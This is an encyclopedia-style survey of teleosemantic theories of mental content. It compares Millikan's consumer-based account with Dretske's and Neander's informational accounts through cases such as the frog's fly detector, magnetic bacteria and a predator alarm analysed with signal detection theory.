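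A pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than a description joined to an instruction. An animal can use a purely descriptive state, such as a belief that there is food by the barn, only by combining it with a goal, which takes some capacity for inference. A hen's food call leads directly to the chick's movement, so the chick does not have to work out that it wants food and that walking over would be a way to get it.

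Artiga argues that this account spreads directive content too widely. Suppose that a signal directs its consumer to produce an effect whenever it has the function of making the consumer produce that effect. Every consumer, by definition, has the function of producing some effect in response to its signals. Every representation then seems to be directive as well as descriptive, so no belief would be purely descriptive. One possible reply is that a directive signal must prompt one particular act. Pain and Mann describe purely descriptive signals as those that correspond to a state of the world without prompting any single action. A belief that it is raining may lead someone to take an umbrella or to stay at home, depending on what else they believe and want. But this reply adds a requirement to the definition of directive content, since having a function that involves some effect is no longer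 enough.

### Oxygen, gravity and other background conditions

For diving to save a beaver, there had to be danger, oxygen to breathe when it surfaced, and gravity of roughly the usual strength. A full explanation of its ancestors' success would therefore mention oxygen and gravity as well as danger. The same is true of the frog, and critics ask whether its visual signal must then represent that the air contains more than 18% oxygen, as well as that there is food.

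Artiga's definition excludes some background conditions because it refers only to the *least detailed* Normal explanation. In Artiga's example, a complete explanation of how hearts circulate blood would mention that gravity stayed constant. The least detailed one would omit gravity but still mention the heart's oxygen supply. So using the least detailed explanation does not by itself guarantee that oxygen will be left out of an explanation of how beavers escape or frogs feed.

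The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Shea and Karl Bergman with a more direct reply, that only conditions specific to the signal count. A condition is specific to a signal if it is not required, and does not Normally hold, when the signal is absent. Beavers need oxygen, and have it, whether or not there has been a splash, so the splash does not represent oxygen.

This reply fits Pain and Mann's reason for positing content, which was to explain why beavers do better by responding to splashes than by diving at random or never diving. Oxygen cannot explain the difference, because it was equally available to beavers that ignored the signal.

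Every bee dance represents nectar, and only the location changes from one dance to another. A rule that excluded everything constant across signals would therefore exclude nectar as well as gravity. Nectar belongs in the content because there is usually none at any given place, whereas gravity is much the same everywhere. This reply is less obviously successful against conditions that hold only some of the time, such as the absence of disease in a frog's prey, which critics have used to argue that Millikan's contents are too specific.

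Millikan seems to favour a different reply, which appeals to the producer. A frog's visual system could have the function of signalling the oxygen level only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about oxygen, and it is not. If this reply is needed, the consumer's requirements alone do not fix content.

### The producer's part

Many philosophers call biosemantics a consumer theory. On this reading, a signal needs a producer to count as a representation, but the producer does not affect what the signal represents. Papineau, whose own theory also emphasises use, applies this idea to vervet monkeys, which run into trees at the leopard call, look down at the snake call and look up at the eagle call. For Papineau, each call's truth condition is the circumstance in which the response would help the monkey survive, so the listeners' behaviour determines what the call means.

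Passages in Millikan's early work support this reading, but Millikan rejects it and gives the producer more attention in later work. Part of the debate began in 2007, when Shea argued that if content depends only on what made the consumer's behaviour succeed, then citing the content does not properly explain the success. Shea proposed adding an input condition, which requires that simple representations also carry information about what they represent.

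Millikan replied that natural information helps explain how a simple signalling system keeps going, but isn't needed to explain why a given piece of behaviour succeeded. Dancing bees must have some way of getting the angle right often enough, or other bees would gain nothing by following them. But to explain why a bee found nectar this morning, on Millikan's view, it is enough that the dance was true and that the bee acted on it in the usual way.

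In a 2017 book, Millikan nevertheless argued that representations always carry natural information about their contents when producers make them in the Normal way. Representations made in other ways can still be false, as when a beaver startled by a falling branch splashes though there is no danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether Millikan's claim adds to the original theory or makes explicit what was already there.

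Withrington adds a causal requirement to an account of animal signals based on benefit to the receiver. In the relevant circumstances, whatever a signal represents must be among the causes that lead the sender to signal. Beavers' splashes can easily meet this requirement, since danger often causes them. The requirement would rule out any content that matters to the receiver but never affects the sender, though a signal could still be wrong much of the time.

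## Content fixed by the cause a signal was selected to respond to

In informational teleosemantics, a state represents whatever condition its producer has the function of responding to or carrying information about, whereas in Millikan's theory content depends mainly on the consumer. Fred Dretske proposed an influential version in 1986, and Karen Neander later developed the fullest one. Both had to explain why perception is about objects in the world rather than the light, sound or other stimuli through which those objects affect an animal's brain.

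### Indication

Dretske's starting point was a relation that he called indication, which involves no minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, an event of type R indicates a condition C if and only if:

- C in fact obtains.
- Given R, the probability of C is 1, so long as certain background conditions hold.

Dretske called these background conditions channel conditions. The vacuum in a thermometer's tube is one example. As long as the vacuum holds, a column at the 20-degree mark guarantees that the air is at 20 degrees. C does not have to cause R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* add that the two might have a common cause, though they must not coincide by chance.

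The first clause makes false indication impossible. If the column stands at 20 when the air is at 15, it does not indicate that the air is at 20. Dretske therefore based content on what a state has the *function* of indicating, because a state can fail to perform its function.

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) presents a dilemma about how strict indication should be. If a state indicates C only when the probability of C given that state is 1, it can acquire its function only in a period when it never occurs without C. But animals make mistakes while they learn, and natural signals are seldom perfect. If a lower probability is enough, the state will indicate too many things. A state that makes a bird peck may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies in general, prey and small dark specks, and perfect correlation can no longer single one out. In his later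 work, Dretske leaned towards the weaker notion but did not define it as clearly. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concluded that the attempt to combine correlation with function had failed, although parts of it pointed towards a better theory.

### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske raised a further problem using the example of certain ocean bacteria that oxygen harms. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that align the cell with the earth's magnetic field. They swim towards magnetic north, which takes them down towards sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths.

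Whether this is misrepresentation depends on how we describe the magnetosomes' function. They have made an error if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because the magnet really did change that field. On the second description, the bacteria die because following the field no longer leads them away from oxygen, as it usually does. Their history fits both descriptions, since their ancestors reached safety by following the field. Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error.

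The real biology is more complicated. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), magnetic bacteria look for a layer of water with their preferred level of oxygen, which may be above or below them. In a pond in Massachusetts, researchers found large numbers that swam towards magnetic south when exposed to high oxygen in the laboratory, which the accepted model could not explain. Biologists may therefore have to revise their account of how magnetosomes help the bacteria. Dretske's puzzle would remain, because one could still ask whether the magnetosomes indicate whatever the bacteria reach by following the field, or only the field itself.

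### The problem of distal content

Perception in general raises the same question. When someone sees a flower, the flower affects a pattern of light, which activates the retina, which sends signals along the optic nerve and deeper into the brain (Piccinini 2022, *Situated Neural Representations*). Each stage correlates with the final brain state and helps cause it. The distality problem is to explain why that state represents the flower and not the light or the retinal activity. We normally assume that it represents the distal object. Someone who sees a chair might walk over and sit on it, which would make little sense if they had represented only a pattern of light.

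Appealing to function does not immediately help. The visual system responds to flowers by responding to the light they reflect, so if selection favoured it for doing the first, selection also favoured it for doing the second. Appealing to the amount of information makes things worse. Martinez, in a review of Neander's *A Mark of the Mental*, cites a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose that a flower X affects a brain state Z only by way of the light Y. Then

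I(X; Z) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The brain state carries at least as much information about the light as about the flower, so a theory that chose whatever the state carried most information about would never favour the flower. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, count this kind of mistake among the main difficulties for theories that rely on information alone.

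Dretske's solution requires an animal to have more than one way of detecting the same thing. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, either of which puts it in state R. R represents neither the snake-shaped image nor the sound, because each can produce R without the other. The snake is common to both cases, but the disjunction "snake-shaped image or rattling sound" is too, so the argument does not rule it out as the content of R.

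Dretske appealed to learning to exclude the disjunction. If the rat can learn to associate a new smell with snakes, that smell will also trigger R, and other stimuli may come to trigger it too. There is then no fixed list of stimuli that R has the function of indicating throughout the rat's life, whereas its function of indicating snakes stays the same.

One objection is that this makes misrepresentation impossible without learning, although some perceptual systems seem to be innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dretske appears to have dropped the general requirement by 1988, which left it unclear how innate systems could represent distal things. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that even learning does not guarantee that misrepresentation is possible.

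Another objection is that R may represent the finite list of stimuli that can trigger it at a given time, so that its content changes as the rat learns. Garson replies that content should follow function, and that no mechanism common to the species has the function of producing R in response to a particular list. The mechanism's function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli learning recruits. This reply is good if the mechanism gets its function only from the evolution of the species. But Dretske thought that an individual's learning can also create functions, in which case a rat trained on a smell might acquire the function of responding to that smell.

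### Response functions

Neander's solution does not depend on learning, but it does require a producer to have the function of responding to a cause. Millikan and Papineau had denied that a producer could have such a function, arguing that a thing's functions are among its effects and that being caused by something is not an effect.

Neander replies in her chapter in *Millikan and Her Critics* (2013) that selection favours parts for what they do, which can include responding to a cause. Someone expecting a call could pick up the phone at random or wait until it rings. The action is the same, but only the second policy is much use. Similarly, the pineal gland secretes melatonin, which makes us sleepy, when the light dims. A gland that secreted it at random would have served our ancestors less well, since they could not see well at night. So the gland has the function of secreting melatonin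 *in response to dimming light*, which Neander calls a response function.

Shea objected that selection does not depend on how an effect comes about, so a mechanism that produced the same benefit at random would have the same function. Neander agrees that selection cannot favour one of two mechanisms that contribute equally to fitness. But mechanisms that respond to different causes often contribute unequally, and then selection can favour one because of what triggers it.

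Martinez accepts response functions but points out that Millikan had already described them in 1984, using the chameleon's skin as an example. Martinez also warns against inferring the signal's function too quickly from the producer's. The pineal gland may have the function of responding to dimming light, but it does not follow that melatonin has the function of carrying information about the time of day. Neander means only that a representation has an information-carrying function if its producer has the corresponding response function. Neander and Millikan therefore both accept that response functions exist but disagree about which functions determine content.

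### What RED represents

Neander's theory covers only sensory and perceptual representations. Its basic claim is that such a state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to with that state. Let RED be a state that red things normally cause in an animal's visual system. If the system has the function of going into RED in response to red, then RED represents that something red is present. RED is false when something else triggers it, as may happen in unusual lighting or in illusions where a surrounding colour changes how a patch looks.

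The system must respond to red things *because they are red*. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes the test that Neander uses for this. Suppose that a ripe red tomato has caused RED. It did so in virtue of being red, and not in virtue of being ripe, if two further things are true:

- If the tomato had been red but not ripe, RED would still have occurred.
- If it had been ripe but not red, RED would not have occurred.

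For the same reason, Neander holds that the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving, and not food.

This test does not exclude the light that the tomato reflects, which also causes RED. Neander therefore adds a second clause. A representation R, produced by a system S, represents C and not some more proximal condition P if:

1. Selection favoured S for producing R in response to C.
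2. If selection also favoured S for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The visual system responds to red surfaces by responding to the light they reflect, not the other way around. Sensitivity to the light was the means of being sensitive to the surfaces, so RED represents a red surface rather than the light. The same reasoning excludes activity in the retina and the optic nerve as what RED represents.

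Neander also needs to explain how an animal could represent a shade that none of its ancestors encountered, since selection cannot have favoured a response that never occurred. She proposes that selection can favour a range of inner states for mirroring a range of colours, with similar states for similar colours. A new state gets its content from its place in the range, much as a new bee dance does.

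Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, argue that Neander's account leaves some contents unsettled. They imagine a system with five states for acceleration. Given the system's history, the first state represents zero, the second represents accelerations up to 1 m/s², and the fifth represents those above 5 m/s², but the third and fourth have never occurred. Neander allows the spacing of the states to differ from the spacing of the accelerations they represent. The boundary between what the third and fourth represent could therefore be at 2 m/s² or at 4 m/s², since the system's history is compatible with both.

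### How far out content should go

Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether the second clause is consistent with Neander's basic idea. The first clause concerns what the system responds to, while the second concerns what responding was *for*. If the second is allowed, it is natural to ask whether frogs respond to small dark things as a means of responding to food. According to Martinez, Neander answers that the second clause is used only to choose among candidates that already satisfy the first. Food does not satisfy the first clause, because a fly's nutritional value makes no difference to what happens in the frog's eye.

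Peter Schulte accepts that the theory is consistent but argues that a hidden property can sometimes pass the first clause. He imagines an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, and they have evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. The potassium causes the colour and so affects the toad's eye. The toad's visual system responds to potassium by responding to red, so the second clause implies that its signal represents potassium. But Neander wanted perception to represent visible properties such as colour. Schulte thinks the theory may also give the wrong results for some real perceptual states, such as those involved in smell.

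Schulte's amended theory relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perceptual state the same while the stimulation at the senses varies. The same cells in a toad's visual system respond to an object 1 cm high whether its image on the retina covers 2 degrees or 32 (at distances of roughly 29 cm and 2 cm). These cases have an object of that size in common, but no single retinal pattern. Schulte adds two conditions for choosing among a state's normal causes. The state represents the most natural one, meaning the least disjunctive, which excludes long lists of retinal patterns. If several are equally natural, it represents the most immediate, which favours the insect's redness over its potassium.

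Garson objects that Schulte's argument for constancy mechanisms is really Dretske's argument for having several routes to the same object, and gives no reason to require this particular kind of route. Schulte could reply that the theory covers only perception within a single sense, but Garson prefers an account that also covers a rat that can see, hear or smell a snake. Garson also thinks that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, and that the potassium case does not concern distality. The signal is about the insect either way, and the only question is whether it represents the insect's redness or its potassium. If Garson is right, the case does not undermine Neander's explanation of why we perceive objects, but it still threatens the claim that we perceive only their visible properties. Schulte has since published a reply.

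Balthazar's objection comes from how constancy mechanisms work. Suppose a visual system treats whichever surface sends the most light to the eye as white. Surface A is white and surface B is grey, and A reflects twice as much of the light that falls on it as B does. In even lighting, bright or dim, A sends the eye twice as much light as B, so the system correctly represents A as white. If three times as much light falls on B as on A, B sends the eye 1.5 times as much light as A, and the system wrongly represents B as white.

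Whenever this system was right, a white surface was present, and one region of the light was brighter than the rest. This pattern in the light is a proximal cause, and it was present just as consistently as the surface. One might reply that being white is a more natural property than being the brightest region, which depends on a comparison. Balthazar answers that surface colour also depends on relations, because an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's orbital and a vacant one.

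The example is deliberately simple, but Balthazar argues that leading models of real colour constancy also rely on complex patterns in the incoming light. Neander's second clause would exclude these patterns from the content, since responding to them was a means of responding to surfaces. But the same clause allows the potassium to count as content, so Schulte cannot restore it without limiting how distant a cause it can pick out.

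### Contents that are not causes

Other critics object to Neander's requirement that a perceptual state represent something that causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Green argues that this requirement gives the wrong content for motion. We seem to see a single thing move from one location to another. Green contends that on Neander's theory, we represent only that something is at one location and then that something is at the other. Two lights flashing one after the other would make this content true, even though nothing moved.

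Ganson objects to Neander's theory using visual cues that are statistically related to an object's distance but not caused by it. A visual system can estimate distance from such cues, yet Neander's theory does not seem to allow the resulting state to represent distance. Dretske's theory can allow this more easily, because on his notion of indication a state can indicate something that does not cause it. But these cues do not guarantee a particular distance, so Dretske would need the weaker notion of indication, which brings back the problem of choosing among many overlapping correlations.

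The causal requirement cannot hold for all thoughts because, as Millikan and others point out, thoughts about tomorrow are never caused by tomorrow. This does not refute Neander's theory, which covers only sensory and perceptual states. But Neander also assumes that most other representations ultimately get their content from these states and perhaps a few core concepts, and it is not clear how a concept of tomorrow could get its content this way. Consumer-based theories avoid this problem because a condition can matter to an action's success without having caused the thought behind the action.

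## Rival answers to what the frog's visual signal represents

Neander holds that the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving, and Millikan that it represents frog food. They agree about how the frog's visual system works but disagree about which part of its history fixes the content. Millikan returned to the example in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024).

### What the experiments found

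The example comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), which notes that a frog will starve among motionless food but leap at a dangled scrap of meat or any small moving object. Earlier researchers had studied the frog's retina with spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues also used plain shapes and things a frog might eat or flee from to find out what each nerve fibre responded to.

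They opened a small flap of bone in the frog's skull and recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, or from the fibres' endings in a part of the brain called the tectum. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. Magnets held small objects against the inner surface, and the experimenters moved the objects by sliding a larger magnet over the outside.

Some fibres responded to sharp edges, some to moving edges and some to dimming light. The ones that made the paper famous, the "net convexity detectors", responded to small dark objects. A disc 3 degrees across or less made them fire, but a long straight edge did not. A dark square slightly wider than the area a fibre covered had no effect when it entered edge first, but a strong effect when it entered corner first. In another test, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front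 of the frog, and the fibre did not fire. It fired when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The official name instead follows their stated rule, which was to name a fibre after the quality that excited it most. The paper therefore lends some support to both sides.

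The frogs in this experiment lay still, so the recordings show what makes the fibres fire, not what makes a frog snap. Philosophers also simplify when they speak of a single signal, because all four groups of fibres run to the tectum, and the cells deeper in the tectum responded differently from all of them.

Jörg-Peter Ewert later studied prey-catching more directly by moving strips of card past toads and counting how often the toads turned towards them. A strip drew many turns when it moved lengthways, like a worm, but few when it moved broadside on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, frogs with damage to the thalamus, another part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. A healthy frog is therefore choosy about size, shape and movement, but nothing in this work suggests that it can see whether something is nutritious.

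### Two sources of indeterminacy

Fodor's version of the problem concerns properties that always occur together. Suppose, unrealistically, that every small, dark, moving thing in the habitat of the frog's ancestors was a fly, and that every fly was small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were then the same events, so they helped the ancestors equally. We can describe the detector's function either way. If the signal's content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained content in naturalistic terms.

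Neander raised a different problem, which remains even if the properties often occur separately. In her example, a population of antelopes evolves a new form of haemoglobin that increases their uptake of oxygen. This lets them live on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, so they eat better, resist disease and leave more offspring. Selection favours the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, since each leads to the next. The frog's detector had a similar chain of effects. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed the frog, which helped it survive and reproduce. The definition of a selected function does not determine which of these effects should fix the signal's content.

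Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, follows Neander in ordering the candidates from means to end. The frog detects small dark things in order to detect flies, and it detects flies in order to detect food. "Low" contents are close to what triggers the signal, and "high" contents are close to what made responding to the signal worthwhile.

Bergman credits Manolo Martínez with the observation that low contents maximise how often the signal is true, while high contents maximise the average benefit of a true signal. Suppose the signal occurs 100 times. Something small, dark and moving is present on 98 of those occasions, and on 70 of them it is food. Suppose also that each meal is worth one unit of fitness and the frog never misses. If the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", it is true 98% of the time, and a true signal brings an average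 of 70/98, or about 0.71 units. If it means "food", it is true only 70% of the time, but every true signal brings one unit. Selected functions alone give no reason to prefer one quantity to the other.

### Five answers

On Neander's account, the signal represents what the frog's visual system causally responds to, and on Millikan's, what the tongue mechanism needs in order to feed the frog. Nicholas Agar combines the two by including every property that was causally responsible for selection, so on his account the signal represents small, dark, moving food.

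In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez looks instead for what explains why these properties occur together. Flies are reliably small, dark, mobile and nutritious because they belong to a natural kind, which Martínez understands as a cluster of properties that some underlying cause holds together. The signal represents that kind, so it means something like "fly". In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Marc Artiga combines this idea with Millikan's theory and applies teleosemantics to neurons that steer a dragonfly towards its prey, which it catches about 95% of the time. If dragonflies hunted only mosquitoes, activity in these neurons would represent something like a mosquito. Predators usually eat several kinds of prey, however, so the represented kind may have to be broad.

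Daniel Dennett and Karl Bergman think there is no single right answer. Papineau once held the same view about animals that lack beliefs and desires. He now holds that the frog's signal represents a flying insect, because the tongue mechanism's own contribution is to catch flying insects. Bergman asks why that contribution is not to catch *non-poisonous* flying insects, since no other part of the frog checks for poison.

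The table applies the five answers to three cases in which the signal occurs. In the moth case, the signal occurs only because the frog's visual system is damaged.

| Theory | Content | Lead pellet | Dangled meat | Pale moth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Error | Correct | Error |
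| Martínez, Artiga | Fly, as a natural kind | Error | Error | Error |
| Dennett, Bergman | No single content | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Neander finds it odd to say that a frog is mistaken about the pellet when every part of its visual system is working as it should. People often make mistakes without malfunctioning, but Neander attributes this to learning and inference, which can produce false conclusions even when the method is sound. The frog's response is presumably innate, so this explanation would not apply to it. Millikan can reply that healthy beavers also raise false alarms.

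Philosophers cannot agree even on which answer a good theory *should* give, and Bergman argues that the best explanation is that the signal's content is indeterminate. Some interpretations are still ruled out. "Lead pellet" is not a candidate, because catching pellets never helped a frog, and a signal that occurs when nothing is there is false on every candidate interpretation. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) adds that a theory on which content is indeterminate must still meet three demands: misrepresentation must be possible, behaviour must make sense in light of the content, and signals must carry information about what they represent. Bergman thinks such a theory can meet all three, though by 2024 Bergman had come to doubt the comparison with vague words like "bald" that had supported the original proposal.

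Accepting indeterminacy would be much less attractive if it spread to human beliefs. Bergman argues that it need not spread, because beliefs take part in inferences that narrow down their contents. The frog's signal leads more or less straight to a tongue movement, so there are no such inferences to narrow down its content.

### The kimu and the uninfected fly

Paul Pietroski challenged Millikan's theory in 1992 with a story about the kimu, creatures that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason.

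On Millikan's theory, B represents an absence of snorf, because that absence made climbing the hill beneficial. Pietroski thinks this is plainly wrong. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it. On Neander's theory, B represents red.

Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it, and asks how else a tortoise could think of something as food, since nutritional value is invisible. Carolyn Price defends the same verdict by arguing that contents should make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But wanting to see red seems reason enough, since people get up early just to watch the sunrise. And if the kimu walk up to the flag, a desire to avoid snorf explains their behaviour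 only if we also attribute a false belief to them, which we have no other reason to do.

Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* gives a real case with a similar structure. Spix's disc-winged bats roost in rolled-up leaves, and a bat inside one calls to guide its companions there. Roosts protect bats from predators, so Withrington argues that on a theory like Millikan's the call should represent, at least in part, a place safe from predators. Biologists, however, describe the call as conveying the roost's location. Millikan might answer that the listeners' function is to reach a roost and that safety is a further effect. The theory would then face Neander's problem again, because it would need a principled way to stop at reaching the roost.

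Another objection is that the contents Millikan assigns are too specific. An infected fly might kill a frog, and so might a crow standing nearby. Only healthy flies eaten in safety helped ancestral frogs, so on her account the signal seems to represent uninfected food with no crow nearby, and so on. Neander makes the same point about male hoverflies, which chase passing females. Selection favoured the chase only because some of those females were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. If the content includes all these conditions, a male that pursues an infertile female has misrepresented her. Agar's answer faces a similar objection, since being uninfected also seems to be among the properties that made the difference to ancestral frogs.

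Millikan replies, as in the case of oxygen, that the frog's visual system is not sensitive to anything that carries information about whether a fly is infected. Martínez and Withrington object that this reply relies on too weak a notion of sensitivity. If most flies are healthy, a *healthy* fly is more likely to be nearby when the signal occurs than when it doesn't, so the signal does carry information about healthy flies.

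Millikan could exclude health from the content by also requiring that the frog's eye respond differently to healthy and infected flies, which it does not. But the eye responds the same way to a fly and a suitably sized pellet, so this requirement would exclude food too and leave something close to Neander's answer. Millikan needs a test that food passes and uninfected food fails, and correlation alone does not provide one.

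### What vision science needs

Neander and Peter Schulte appeal to science to settle the matter. According to mainstream theories of vision, an animal gets from light to a useful response by processing information in stages. The visual system first represents surface features such as size, shape and motion, and only then any hidden properties that matter to the animal. If the frog's signal represented only food, this explanation would lose its early stages. Neander therefore thinks that scientists need content such as "small, dark and moving" to explain what a frog can and cannot see.

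Withrington agrees that the question should be settled by science but thinks that Neander and Schulte have misread the evidence. The researchers they cite describe their subject as the recognition of *prey*. David Ingle wrote about how frogs discriminate appropriate prey, and Ewert described a toad as taking an artificial stimulus for a prey animal. On Withrington's reading, being small and moving is the *means* by which the animal recognises prey, and nutrition explains why that ability evolved, but neither is what the animal recognises. This view also counts against Millikan's, because it implies that a frog that snaps at dangled meat has mistaken it for a live animal, even though the frog has found food.

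If Withrington is right, there is an independent standard for judging the theories, and Bergman's argument from disagreement is much weaker. But researchers may call a cell a prey detector simply because it usually helps to catch prey, without meaning to choose between "prey" and "small moving thing". Withrington also allows that scientists may need further contents to describe the steps of visual processing. Both sets of explanations can then be right, but about different things. A theory of how the frog's brain computes its response has to refer to visible features, while a theory of why the frog snaps has to specify what counts as a successful catch.

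### Detectable causes and undetectable conditions

On informational theories like Neander's, a perceptual state can represent only what the animal can detect. A healthy frog's signals will therefore usually be accurate in ordinary conditions, but this accuracy may do the frog little good. If someone drops suitably sized lead pellets into its pond, the frog's signals will remain accurate while it eats them.

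On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual signals represent food, which the frog detects by responding to small, dark, moving things. How well this works depends partly on the pond. Adding pellets to the pond makes the signals less reliable without changing the frog or what the signals represent.

The same holds of "fly", since a frog cannot detect membership of a natural kind any more than it can detect protein. But biologists would recognise flies as a category without mentioning frogs. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez contrasts the "accessible bugs" of the 1959 paper with Millikan's "frog food", and suspects that Millikan's theory leads further, to "something good for frogs". A signal with that content would track how useful things are to the animal, and might carry little information about what they are like in themselves.

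Neander's theory also requires a past link between small dark things and food, because otherwise selection would not have favoured frogs that responded to small dark things. Neander uses that link to explain why the frog has its signal, whereas Millikan holds that it also helps determine what the signal means.

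## Normal conditions and how often a signal is right

If the frog's signal means food, someone who drops lead pellets into its pond can make most of its signals false. Consumer-based teleosemantics allows for this because a signal's content depends on the past occasions when the response to it succeeded, even if those occasions were rare.

### Normal does not mean usual

A Normal explanation covers only the cases in which something performs its function. Reaching an egg is therefore a Normal condition for a sperm cell, although nearly all sperm die without doing so. The conditions that sperm usually meet are mostly ones in which they fail.

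Reliability theories instead base a signal's content on what the signal usually occurs with. The two approaches give different results for an example in Artiga's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014). Fine hairs at the rear of a cockroach's abdomen are sensitive to moving air. When the air moves fast enough, a set of neurons fires and the cockroach takes evasive action. On a reliability theory, the firing would presumably represent fast-moving air. On Artiga's view, which is close to Millikan's, it represents a predator, because evasion helped only when there was one. Artiga thinks the signal is probably false most of the time.

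### An alarm that is usually false

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan requires only that signals matched their conditions "often enough" for consumers to benefit. An invented example shows how undemanding this can be. Suppose that a predator is near an animal on 1% of occasions, and that the animal's detector fires on 95% of those occasions and on 10% of the rest. Over 10,000 occasions:

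- A predator is nearby on 100, and the detector fires on 95 of them.
- No predator is nearby on 9,900, and the detector fires on 990 of them.

There are 1,085 alarms, of which 95 are true, or about 9%.

Now suppose that missing a predator costs the animal 200 units of fitness, that a needless flight costs 1, and that fleeing from a real predator costs nothing. If the probability that a predator is nearby is p, staying costs 200p on average and fleeing costs 1 − p. Fleeing is therefore better when

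1 − p < 200p, that is, when p > 1/201.

The threshold for fleeing is a predator probability of about 0.5%. An alarm raises the probability to about 9%, and silence lowers it to about 0.06%. The animal therefore does best to flee at every alarm and stay put otherwise, even though ten out of eleven flights are needless.

A stricter detector would give fewer false alarms but miss more predators. On a standard statistical model, a detector that had equally good evidence but fired on only 1% of safe occasions would catch about 73% of predators. The table compares the total losses over 10,000 occasions.

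| Policy | Needless flights | Missed predators | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 0 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Always flee | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Flee at every alarm | 990 | 5 | 1,990 |
| Flee at every alarm, stricter detector | 99 | 27 | 5,499 |

With the stricter detector, about 42% of alarms are true, and the animal makes 126 mistakes instead of 995. But those 126 mistakes together do nearly three times as much harm as the 995, so selection would favour the detector whose alarms are more often false.

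The model comes from signal detection theory, which separates two influences on accuracy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* calls them discriminability (how well the evidence distinguishes two conditions) and response bias (how cautiously the decision maker responds to that evidence). The two detectors differ only in response bias.

Peter Godfrey-Smith brought these ideas into the debate about representation in 1991. He also distinguished two kinds of reliability, which Nanay uses to generalise the "better safe than sorry" argument. A signal has Cartesian reliability if the condition usually holds when the signal occurs, and Jamesian reliability if the signal usually occurs when the condition holds. The original detector's Cartesian reliability is 9% and its Jamesian reliability is 95%. Improving one often makes the other worse, and which matters more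 to the animal depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### What the alarm represents

On a consumer-based theory, the alarm represents a predator nearby, because that is what made fleeing worthwhile. The alarm is false 990 of the 1,085 times it occurs.

Dretske's strict notion of indication requires a probability of 1, so no alarm indicates a predator, not even the 95 true ones. Dretske could treat the absence of wind and other disturbances as a channel condition, so that the alarm guarantees a predator as long as nothing disturbs the detector. But he would then need to say what counts as a disturbance without simply listing whatever causes false alarms, whereas Millikan's theory doesn't need channel conditions.

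If carrying information only requires changing a probability, the alarm carries a good deal of information about predators, because a predator is about nine times as likely given the alarm. But the alarm also raises the probability of wind, or of whatever else sets it off, so carrying information in this sense does not explain why it should mean "predator". Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao add that signals carry such information whether or not anything uses them successfully.

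A signal can therefore have the function of corresponding to a condition even if it is usually false. Past successes must have happened because it was true, but it could have been false most of the time even while selection was shaping the system.

Selection does require the detector to track predators to some degree, however. Suppose the detector fired equally often whether or not a predator was nearby. A predator would then be just as likely after an alarm as after silence, so the same response would be best in both cases. Animals that heeded the alarm could do no better than animals that ignored it, so selection would not have favoured heeding it.

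### Should content require information?

Shea's input condition would build a correlation of this kind into the definition of content, at least for simple organisms. Without it, he argued, the alarm's content would by definition be whatever makes fleeing succeed. Explaining an animal's escape by saying its alarm was true would then be circular, like explaining why a pill makes people sleep by saying it has a "dormitive virtue".

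On his definition, a signal R carries *correlational information* about a condition C if, for some common natural reason and within some region of space and time,

chance(C given R) > chance(C given no R).

In the example, these chances are about 9% and 0.06%. On Shea's account, R represents C only if R carries this information and the information helps explain why the signalling system exists. Shea also keeps the requirement that C be the condition that made the consumer's behaviour successful.

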